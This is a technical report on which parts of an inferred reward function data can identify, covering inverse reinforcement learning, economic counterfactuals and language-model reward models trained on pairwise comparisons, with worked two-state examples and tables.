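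Kline and Tamer (2012), in *Bayesian Inference in a Class of Partially Identified Models*, use no prior for the unidentified part. From the posterior of φ_I, they calculate the probability that at least one parameter value compatible with φ_I has a certain property, and the probability that all of them do. In one of their examples, which concerns people's utility functions, the data may show that a variable must raise utility, or only that it could. With the same limits of −3 and 3 and 100 choices per state, the probability that a is positive for every compatible reward is close to 1. The probability that r(1,stay) is negative for at least one compatible reward is also close to 1, but the probability that it is negative for all of them is close to zero, since that would require a to exceed 6.

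## Deciding which conclusions depend on the unidentified part

People usually infer a reward function in order to compare two policies, predict what an agent would do under new rules, or decide what a machine should do in a new environment. Some of these conclusions depend only on the identified part of the reward, so the choice of prior stops affecting them once there are enough data.

### A test for conclusions

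As before, let f(R) be whatever unlimited data would reveal about a reward function R. Let g(R) be the quantity the analyst wants to know. Skalse and colleagues call the data sufficient for g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

so that g takes a single value across each equivalence class. Their condition involves no prior, but it fits directly into Gustafson's scheme. If g passes the test, it is a function of φ_I alone, and its posterior concentrates on one value under every conditional prior. If g varies within the agent's class, its limiting posterior is whatever the conditional prior makes it.

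For soft-optimal behaviour, the difference in return between two policies that start in the same state does not depend on the unidentified part of the reward. Potential shaping subtracts the same h(s₀) from both returns, and successor redistribution changes neither. The return of a single policy does depend on the unidentified part. Under the three rewards in the first section's table, staying in state 2 forever earns 5.545, 2.773 or 0, while leaving for state 1 and staying there earns 2.773, 0 or −2.773, so the difference is 2.77 under each reward. With independent normal priors (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and unlimited data, the posterior standard deviation is zero for the difference but 1.10 for the return from staying in state 2.

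The sign of a single reward also depends on the unidentified part. The reward for leaving state 2 is positive in one row of that table, zero in another and negative in the third.

If the temperature λ is unknown, the data also cannot determine the size of the difference in return, because it is proportional to λ. They can still determine which policy is better. Skalse and colleagues find that almost every kind of data they study is enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which give only an order and so cannot determine choices between gambles.

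### When the environment changes

These results assume that the transitions stay the same. Suppose someone now blocks the way out of state 1, so that both actions leave the agent there, while the rewards r(s,a) do not change. Since both actions lead to the same place, the agent prefers the one with the larger immediate reward. The formulas for the compatible rewards give

r(1,move) − r(1,stay) = 1.386 − 0.5[V(2) − V(1)]

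where V is the value function in the original environment. The 1.386 comes from the data and V(2) − V(1) comes from the conditional prior. If V(2) exceeds V(1) by more than 2.773, the agent disliked moving and put up with it for the sake of the destination. It would then prefer "stay" once moving led nowhere. The three rewards in the first section's table predict that the agent at the blocked exit chooses "move" 50%, 80% and 94% of the time.

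A prior on the rewards turns this range into a probability. As we saw earlier, independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, combined with unlimited data, give V(2) − V(1) a mean of 0.555 and a variance of 0.8σ². The difference between the two rewards therefore has a mean of 1.386 − 0.277 = 1.109 and a variance of 0.25 × 0.8σ² = 0.2σ². "Stay" is preferred when this difference is negative, which has probability Φ(−1.109/(0.447σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

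| Prior standard deviation σ | Probability that the agent prefers "stay" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 40% |

Before any data, the probability is 50% for every σ. From the same unlimited record, an analyst with σ = 1 would conclude that the data have settled the question, while one with σ = 10 would conclude that they have left it almost as uncertain as before. The prior mean also matters. If the analyst with σ = 1 expected both rewards in state 2 to be 1 instead of 0, the probability would rise from 0.7% to 5.6%.

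Hard limits on the rewards can make the prediction pass the test. Suppose the analyst is sure that every reward lies between −1.3 and 1.3. The compatible rewards satisfy r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) = 1.386 + 0.5[V(2) − V(1)], and the limits keep the left-hand side below 2.6. V(2) − V(1) is then below 2.43, so the agent prefers "move" under every compatible reward, whatever the shape of the prior inside the limits. With limits of −3 and 3, V(2) − V(1) could be as high as 4.92, and the prediction fails the test again.

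### Observing behaviour in a second environment

The observer could also watch what the agent does at the blocked exit. If it chooses "move" 75% of the time there, then r(1,move) − r(1,stay) = log 3 = 1.099, and V(2) − V(1) must be 0.575. The two values can then only shift together. Raising both by c adds 0.5c to every reward, so the only undetectable change left is a constant added to all four. The data fix every difference between the rewards, but their average keeps its prior standard deviation of 0.5σ. The two environments supply four log-ratios for three unknowns, so the data could also show that no single reward explains both sets of choices.

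Cao and colleagues prove a general version. A reward change escapes detection in both environments only if it is a shaping term in both, which requires functions w and w̃ of the state such that

w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s') for every s and a

where the tildes mark the second environment. They call the two environments value-distinguishing if this forces w or w̃ to be constant. In that case, either no reward is consistent with both policies or the reward is identified up to a constant. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same condition by asking when two different shaping terms could turn one reward into the same new reward. With n states and k actions there are nk equations and 2n unknowns, so the condition should hold if the actions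 differ enough in their effects. Changing only the discount factor can be enough, as it is in the two-state example.

Two environments that pass this test may still be too similar to help. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies do not become large errors in the solution. Suppose that moving out of state 1 now fails 1% of the time instead of always. The pair is still value-distinguishing, but with 10,000 choices per state in each environment, the standard error of V(2) − V(1) would be about 10, compared with less than 0.1 when the exit is blocked. An analyst whose conditional prior had a standard deviation of 0.89 would learn almost nothing from the second environment.

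Perfectly optimal agents reveal less in each environment, so an observer needs to see them in more environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study such agents when the reward depends only on the state. They separate two sources of ambiguity. "Representational" ambiguity exists because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change behaviour in any environment, and they regard it as a choice of units. "Experimental" ambiguity arises when two rewards explain the behaviour in one environment equally well, and the right experiments can remove it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, but it might also like a square y that lies on the way. In a maze with different walls, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which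 shows how much it values one relative to the other.

If the experimenter can choose any transitions, a logarithmic number of environments is enough. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by elimination, letting the agent choose between pairs of states in which it can remain forever. One environment can hold many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. The probability at which the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and a binary search finds this probability for all states at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 20 environments.

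Because real experimenters have fewer options, Amin and Singh also propose choosing each environment from a fixed list to shrink the set of compatible rewards as much as possible in the worst case. They measure the set's size by its volume or its probability under a prior. They simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of their many attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

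All of these results assume that the agent's reward is the same everywhere. If blocking the exit also makes the agent dislike state 1, combining the two records gives the wrong answer, although the spare log-ratio might reveal the conflict.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The blocked-exit calculation used rewards of the form r(s,a). If rewards can also depend on the next state, successor redistribution makes transfer harder. Suppose that "move" in state 1 succeeds 80% of the time in the environment where the observer watched the agent, and 90% in the new environment where the analyst wants to use the reward. Suppose also that the data imply an average reward of 1 for moving. A reward of −201 for success and 809 for failure fits the data, since 0.8 × (−201) + 0.2 × 809 = 1. In the new environment, the average reward for moving becomes 0.9 × (−201) + 0.1 × 809 = −100.

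Any other target would have worked as well as −100. The two requirements are linear equations in the rewards for the possible next states, and they always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to prove that a reward that fits the original data perfectly can have any average in the new environment for each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The theorem covers all data computable from Q-values, including every kind of policy in their catalogue.

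The result holds only when rewards depend on the next state, because redistribution cannot change r(s,a). Policies still do not determine potential shaping, which is why the blocked exit was hard to predict. Skalse and colleagues caution that restricting rewards to r(s,a) is an assumption about the agent. Adding states can always turn a problem with next-state rewards into one without them, but the observer may have no data on those states.

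The theorem also establishes only what is possible. If the analyst gives the rewards for success and failure independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average reward in the new environment has a posterior mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With a prior standard deviation of 100, the posterior standard deviation is 12. An average reward of −100 is consistent with the data in both cases, and only the prior makes it improbable.

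### Counterfactuals in economics

Economists call a prediction about behaviour under changed conditions a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which ones pass the test. They start from an anchor action J. Once its rewards r_J are given, the data determine the rewards of every other action a:

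r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − γT_a)(I − γT_J)⁻¹

Here r_a lists the rewards of action a in each state, T_a is the matrix of that action's transition probabilities, and b_a depends on the observed policy. In the two-state example with "stay" as the anchor, the matrix A for "move" has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

Now suppose an intervention multiplies the rewards of each action a by a matrix H_a, adds known amounts, and perhaps alters the transitions so that A_a becomes Ã_a. The new behaviour is identified exactly when

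H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J for every action a other than J

The condition requires that any reward change that was undetectable before the intervention remain undetectable afterwards. The known amounts do not appear in the condition, so they do not affect whether it holds. Blocking the exit does not change the rewards, but it changes the first row of A from (2, −1) to (1, 0), so the condition fails.

| Intervention | Is the new behaviour identified? |
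|---|---|
| Adding amounts fixed in advance to some rewards | Yes |
| Multiplying all rewards by the same number | Yes |
| Removing an action, if no states disappear with it | Yes |
| Multiplying some rewards but not others | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group of people another group's rewards | Only in special cases |
| Changing the transitions | Generally not |

A fixed bonus is safe because the original reward drops out of the calculation. Adamczyk and colleagues prove a relation between the value functions of two rewards. For a bonus g(s,a), it implies that the gain in value W satisfies

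W(s) = λ log Σ π(a|s) exp([g(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) W(s')]/λ)

which contains only the bonus, the transitions and the observed policy π. If someone pays the agent 1 each time it stays in state 1, solving this gives W(1) = 0.40 and W(2) = 0.07, and the probability of staying in state 1 rises from 0.20 to 0.44. Every compatible reward leads to these numbers.

Unlike the effect of adding a bonus, the effect of doubling a reward depends on which of the first section's three rewards the agent has. Doubling the agent's reward for leaving state 2 would raise the probability of leaving from 20% to 70%, keep it at 20%, or reduce it to 2%.

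Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how this happens in a model of firms that enter and leave a market. To estimate such a model, researchers usually have to set entry costs, fixed costs or scrap values to zero. Setting fixed costs to zero makes the estimated profits too high, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values must also be high to explain why firms do not enter more often. The model then predicts that firms would enter and leave repeatedly to collect a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs. Setting scrap values to zero makes the estimated entry costs too low or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

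In their second application, Kalouptsidi and colleagues used real data on whether American field owners plant crops. An earlier study by Paul Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices, which they treated as a measure of the value function. In the terms used here, the prices supply φ_N. With the added data, they rejected the assumption of zero costs. Both versions of the model still predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, because that counterfactual is identified. But their predictions for the effect of a higher replanting cost, similar to a fertilizer tax, differed even in direction.

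Predicting how well off people would be is harder than predicting what they would do. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying welfare. When all rewards are doubled, for instance, the new behaviour is identified but the welfare gain is not. In the two-state example, adding 100 to every original reward would not change any choice, but it would increase the welfare gain from doubling by 200.

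Correct assumptions about the form of the reward can identify some counterfactuals that behaviour data alone cannot. For example, many studies predict what would happen if a market became more volatile, which changes the transitions. Most of these predictions are identified under the parametric forms used in these studies, but not without them. For counterfactuals that stay unidentified, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, computes the range of possible answers and shows how it shrinks as the analyst adds mild restrictions one at a time.

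The condition above assumes that the distribution of people's random shifts in taste is known. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, drop that assumption for choices between two actions and combine Bayesian inference with results on partial identification. They apply the method to John Rust's model of when a bus company replaces its engines. They find that assumptions about the taste shifts can considerably affect the estimated rewards but have little effect on most of the counterfactual choice probabilities, so a prediction can be well determined even when the reward is not.

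### Averaging over the compatible rewards

Sometimes an analyst has to choose a policy for a new environment without further data. For this case, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose minimizing the average regret (the return lost by not following the best policy) over the compatible rewards. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, and the best possible return does not depend on which policy the analyst picks, so planning with the average reward minimizes the average regret. Similarly, under any prior, an analyst who wants to maximize expected return needs only the posterior mean of the reward.

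The compatible rewards have no average unless one limits them. Lazzati and Metelli put bounds on the value function and on the advantages, and take the uniform average, or centroid, of the compatible rewards inside those bounds. After rescaling, the centroids are:

| Behaviour model | Centroid |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log[π(a\|s) / max π(a'\|s)] |
| Perfectly optimal, in states the expert visits | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for the others |

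For a soft-optimal agent, the centroid of the compatible rewards is again the log-policy, scaled by λ. Averaging these rewards uniformly means averaging V uniformly between −C and C in every state, whatever the policy is, so V averages to zero and leaves λ log π. The centroid is the limiting posterior mean under a prior in which V is uniform and independent of the policy. Lazzati and Metelli write that they use the uniform distribution only as a mathematical tool and do not assume the expert's reward really comes from it, but the choice of policy is the same with or without that assumption.

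They argue for these bounds on the grounds that the usual uniform prior over a cube of rewards favours some policies over others. Independent normal priors do this too. In the two-state example, normal priors give a perfectly optimal agent a 13% chance of staying in both states and a 30% chance of moving in both. But the probability of each policy is part of the prior on φ_I, and it has no influence once the policy is known. The result then depends on the distribution within the equivalence class, and the new bounds make their own assumption about that distribution, which is that the agent is on average equally well off in every state.

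When policies are random, equal volumes of compatible rewards do not give policies equal probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli prove that every sufficiently random soft-optimal policy has the same volume of compatible rewards within their bounds. But the policy's prior density also depends on the Jacobian from the change of coordinates, so a uniform distribution over their set of rewards favours nearly deterministic policies. This problem does not arise for perfectly optimal agents, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and equal volumes give them equal probabilities.

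If the reward is the log of the expert's policy, a soft-optimal agent reproduces that policy in any environment, because V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equations whatever the transitions are. Lazzati and Metelli plan for return without the entropy bonus, so their policy can differ from the expert's. It tends to favour states where the expert's choices were most predictable, because log π is closest to zero there.

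Their simulations, run on 10-by-10 grids with the arrow actions reversed so that "left" moved the agent right, show a similar pattern. The centroid policy closely resembled an imitation policy designed to reproduce how often the expert took each action in each state. The main difference was that the centroid policy gave all the expert's states equal weight, while the imitation policy favoured those the expert visited often. Because the simulations compared the centroid policy with imitation rather than measuring its return under a known true reward, they show what the method does but not whether an expert would approve.

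If the actions in the two-state example are reversed, "stay" switches the state and "move" keeps the agent where it is. The centroid policy repeats the expert's usual actions, so it remains in state 1 forever. That is right if the expert liked the actions themselves, but wrong if it wanted to be in state 2. Repeating the actions is best when V(2) − V(1) is below 1.386. With independent normal priors of mean zero, the probability of this is 82% if σ = 1 and 62% if σ = 3. An analyst with a prior mean of 1 for the rewards in state 2 would be almost indifferent between remaining in state 1 and going to state 2.

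### Planning for the worst case

An alternative is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose every reward lies between −3 and 3, and the agent starts in state 1 of the reversed environment. Remaining there could lose up to 7.1 compared with going to state 2 and staying, and going could lose up to 8.9 compared with remaining. The agent minimizes its largest expected loss by randomizing, going to state 2 with probability 0.44, which limits that loss to 3.9.

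This rule needs no distribution over the compatible rewards, but it needs the limits, because without them every policy could have infinite regret. Widening them to −10 and 10 raises the guaranteed maximum loss to 13.3, and the agent then goes with probability 0.48. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias a particular set of limits introduces, and that the rule can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. They are equally critical of the common practice of planning with whichever compatible reward an algorithm returns. In the reversed environment, planning with the reward in the top row of the first section's table would send the agent to state 2, while planning with the one in the middle row would keep it in state 1.

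## Reward models trained on comparisons of text answers

Developers often train language models using human judgements. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x,y) that fits these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. In this report's terms, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. No state follows the answer, so transitions and discounting play no role, and the undetectable part of the reward is much simpler.

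### One constant for each prompt

The usual likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model, the same rule as for noisy comparisons of trajectories:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

Adding any number c(x) to the rewards of all answers to prompt x does not change the probability that one of those answers is preferred to another. The reward differences within each prompt are therefore the identified part φ_I, and the constants c(x) are φ_N. With N prompts and k answers to each, there are N × k rewards. Comparisons within prompts identify N × (k − 1) independent differences and leave N constants, one per prompt, undetermined.

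This count is correct only if the comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, the prompt has two unknown constants instead of one.

With three or more answers, the data can also contradict the model. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, then under the model they must be 2 for A over C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores fit exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Even if the data pass this test, the scores may not measure quality, because if people choose concise answers or familiar formats by default, without weighing the content, the fitted reward includes that habit.

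### How much prior variance remains

Suppose the rewards of k answers to one prompt have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance σ². We can write each reward as the average for the prompt plus a deviation from it:

r(x,y) = r̄(x) + d(x,y)

The average reward has a prior variance of σ²/k and is independent of the deviations from it. Unlimited connected comparisons determine every deviation but leave the distribution of the average unchanged. Each reward therefore retains 1/k of its prior variance. This remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the shared average, so any two rewards have a posterior correlation of 1.

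For example, suppose σ = 1 and people prefer the first of two answers 73% of the time, so their rewards differ by 1. The two rewards have posterior means of 0.5 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.71, but the difference between them has no uncertainty.

With 100 answers, the standard deviation of each reward would fall to a tenth of its prior value, even though nobody has said whether any answer is good. As with many actions in one state, this happens because we treat the rewards as independent. If we add a component with variance τ² that all answers to a prompt share, each reward's posterior variance becomes τ² + σ²/k for k answers. When τ = σ, at least half of the prior variance remains however many answers people compare.

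### Direct preference optimization as a choice of representative

Developers usually train the language model to maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the log-ratio between their new and old probabilities. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

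where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to fit the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one with Z(x) = 1. Since β log Z(x) is the value V of the prompt, this reward is again the representative with V = 0.

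*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that every class also has a representative of the form β log π(y|x), the log-policy, which needs no reference policy. The table gives several representatives for the example above, with β = 1 and only two possible answers.

| Rule | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of zero | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| β log(π/π_ref), reference probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
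| β log(π/π_ref), reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.93 |
| β log π | −0.31 | −1.31 |

The score β log(π/π_ref), averaged over the reference policy's answers to a prompt, equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π). This average is lowest for the prompts where training changed the policy most, so comparing scores across prompts partly compares how far the policy moved on each one.

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the result to answers that a model writes piece by piece. The constant can then differ for each partial answer as well as each prompt, and each class again has one representative of the log-ratio form.

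### Uses that depend on the constant

The constant c(x) does not affect the ranking of answers to a prompt, the choice of the best of several answers, or the optimal policy, but it can affect training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that omitting the β log Z(x) term leaves the optimum unchanged but can make gradient estimates noisy and training unstable.

Comparisons of scores across prompts do depend on c(x). *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and two answers to another score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the preferred answer to the second. Subtracting each pair's average turns both pairs of scores into 0.5 and −0.5.

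Fixed reward thresholds have the same problem. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) wanted to stop generating answers once they had a good enough one. They found that typical rewards varied too much between prompts for a single threshold, so they used the 99th percentile of each prompt's own reward distribution as the benchmark. Adding c(x) shifts the benchmark and the scores by the same amount. Their method achieved the same reward as generating a fixed number of answers, but with 15–35% fewer answers.

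Scores can also correlate well with human labels overall but rank answers to the same prompt poorly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a language model that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. The correlation with reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing answers by these scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random choice. In a test with two answers per prompt, asking the model to compare them directly raised this figure from 21% to 61%. The differences between prompts in the original scores may have been real information, but they could not help choose among answers to the same prompt.

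### Centring and its cost

A common remedy, centring, adds a penalty during training that pulls the average of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Xu and colleagues tested it in a system that turns unlabelled answers into extra training data for each user. The system labels an answer good or bad by comparing its score with one threshold for all prompts. In four settings, centring alone changed accuracy for users seen in training by at most 0.1 percentage points. Adding the unlabelled answers reduced accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. We would expect this if centring affects only c(x), which changes whether an answer's score passes the threshold but not how two answers to the same prompt rank. *BaseReward* (2025), which trains a reward model for images and text, tried penalty weights up to 0.1 and left the penalty out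 of its default setup.

Centring assumes that the average quality of the compared answers is the same for every prompt. Suppose the true rewards are 6 and 5 for two excellent answers to one prompt, and −5 and −6 for two poor answers to another. After centring, the better poor answer scores 0.5 and the second excellent answer scores only −0.5.

The penalty can also affect the part of the reward that the comparisons identify. If a prompt has comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the penalty pulls both r(A) + r(B) and r(B) + r(C) towards zero. The difference between these sums is r(A) − r(C), so the penalty pulls r(A) and r(C) together. Subtracting each prompt's average after training avoids this. Subtracting a running mean of all scores, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reward centring, removes only one constant for the whole data set and leaves the differences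 between prompts unchanged.

Another option is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, as *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) does. The difference is the log-odds that people would prefer the new answer to the reference, and comparisons can identify it. It shows whether the new answer is better than the reference, but not whether the reference is good.

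### Uncertainty before and after removing the constant

Many recent methods estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, warned that if the models add different constants to their scores for a prompt, the median and minimum of those scores are meaningless. Suppose one model prefers A to B by 1 and another prefers B to A by 2. If the second model's scores are much higher than the first's, the minimum comes from the first model and A wins, but if they are much lower, the minimum comes from the second and B wins.

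Several later methods nevertheless use raw scores. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes an ensemble baseline that takes the smallest reward among its members, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses the variance of ten scores for the same prompt and answer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that replaces the reward with μ − σ²/(2β), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an answer's score.

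A variance penalty on raw scores can reverse a preference that every model in the ensemble shares. The table applies the rule of Hahami and colleagues, with β = 1, to two models that both prefer A. The rows differ only in the second model's constant, which rises by 4.

| Second model's constant | Scores for A | Scores for B | Penalized score, A | Penalized score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
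| 4 | 0.5 and 5.5 | −0.5 and 2.5 | −3.25 | −1.25 |

In the second row, the rule chooses B. The shift increases the variance of A's score more than B's because the second model also gives A a larger margin over B. If the constants were uncorrelated with the models' other disagreements, they would add the same penalty to both answers and the ranking would not change. In an ensemble of five or ten models, some correlation will usually arise by chance.

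*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several such methods, trains its ensembles with the centring penalty and describes this as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Its ensemble uncertainty is therefore mostly the uncertainty that remains after the constant is removed. That suits ranking, but it would be far too small to measure uncertainty about absolute quality. For instance, the penalty that Xu and colleagues use corresponds to a normal prior on each pair's average with a standard deviation of about 7. Because the comparisons do not constrain this average, a sufficiently flexible network would set it to exactly zero in every training run, and the ensemble would show no spread in it.

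*RewardUQ* also tests a Bayesian method that puts a normal prior on the weights of the network's last layer. The uncertainty of an answer's score still includes uncertainty about the shared constant. To bound a preference probability, the paper subtracts the lower limit for one answer from the upper limit for the other, and vice versa. This counts the constant's uncertainty twice, when it should cancel. In the earlier example with two answers and unlimited data, limits one standard deviation either side of each reward would put the preference probability between 0.40 and 0.92, even though the data fix it at 0.73. Computing the variance of the difference directly would avoid this error.

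Other recent work does remove the constant. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all items to sum to zero before it measures uncertainty. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) split the expected disagreement between judges into a part from each judge's constant for the prompt and a part from errors that vary between answers. If four judges agree on every difference in score between answers but have constants of 0, 1, 2 and 3, their disagreement is 1.25 for every answer. Putting each judge's scores on a common overall scale does not remove this disagreement, but taking the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt does. Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all judges share, even if the error varies between answers and so affects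 which one wins.

### What shared weights do

A real reward model does not have a separate number for each answer. It computes every score with the same weights, which ties the constants of different prompts together. Suppose the reward is

r(x,y) = w₁ × length(y) + w₂ × medical(x)

where length is in hundreds of words and medical(x) is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for others. The second term cancels from every comparison within a prompt, so w₂ keeps its prior distribution. Suppose the comparisons show that w₁ = 1. If answers to a medical prompt are 400 and 500 words long, and answers to a cooking prompt are 100 and 200 words long, a model with w₂ = 0 scores the medical answers 3 points higher. A model with w₂ = −3 gives both prompts the same scores and fits the comparisons equally well.

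If the analyst leaves out the second term, as in a model with no features that depend only on the prompt, the posterior contains no uncertainty about the 3-point gap. Nobody has compared a medical answer with a cooking answer, so this certainty comes entirely from the form of the model. A Gaussian prior on shared weights, which *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses, has a similar but weaker effect, because it makes some combinations of constants more probable than others. In a neural network, the corresponding assumptions come from the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, and they are much harder to write down.

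Shared weights also determine the scores of answers that nobody has compared. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task, using the same data but different random seeds. The models' accuracy on familiar data had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time in both tasks that used comparisons. People could settle those disagreements by comparing the new answers, unlike a disagreement about c(x), which would remain however many answers to the same prompt they compared.

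Evidence about the constants has to come from other kinds of data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, do not have this ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues for asking people to compare answers to different prompts. If comparisons already connect the answers within each of N prompts, N − 1 comparisons that link all the prompts together, each repeated often enough to measure its probability, would leave a single constant for the whole data set. People would need a common standard for judging, say, a medical answer against a recipe, and the constants would then reflect that standard.
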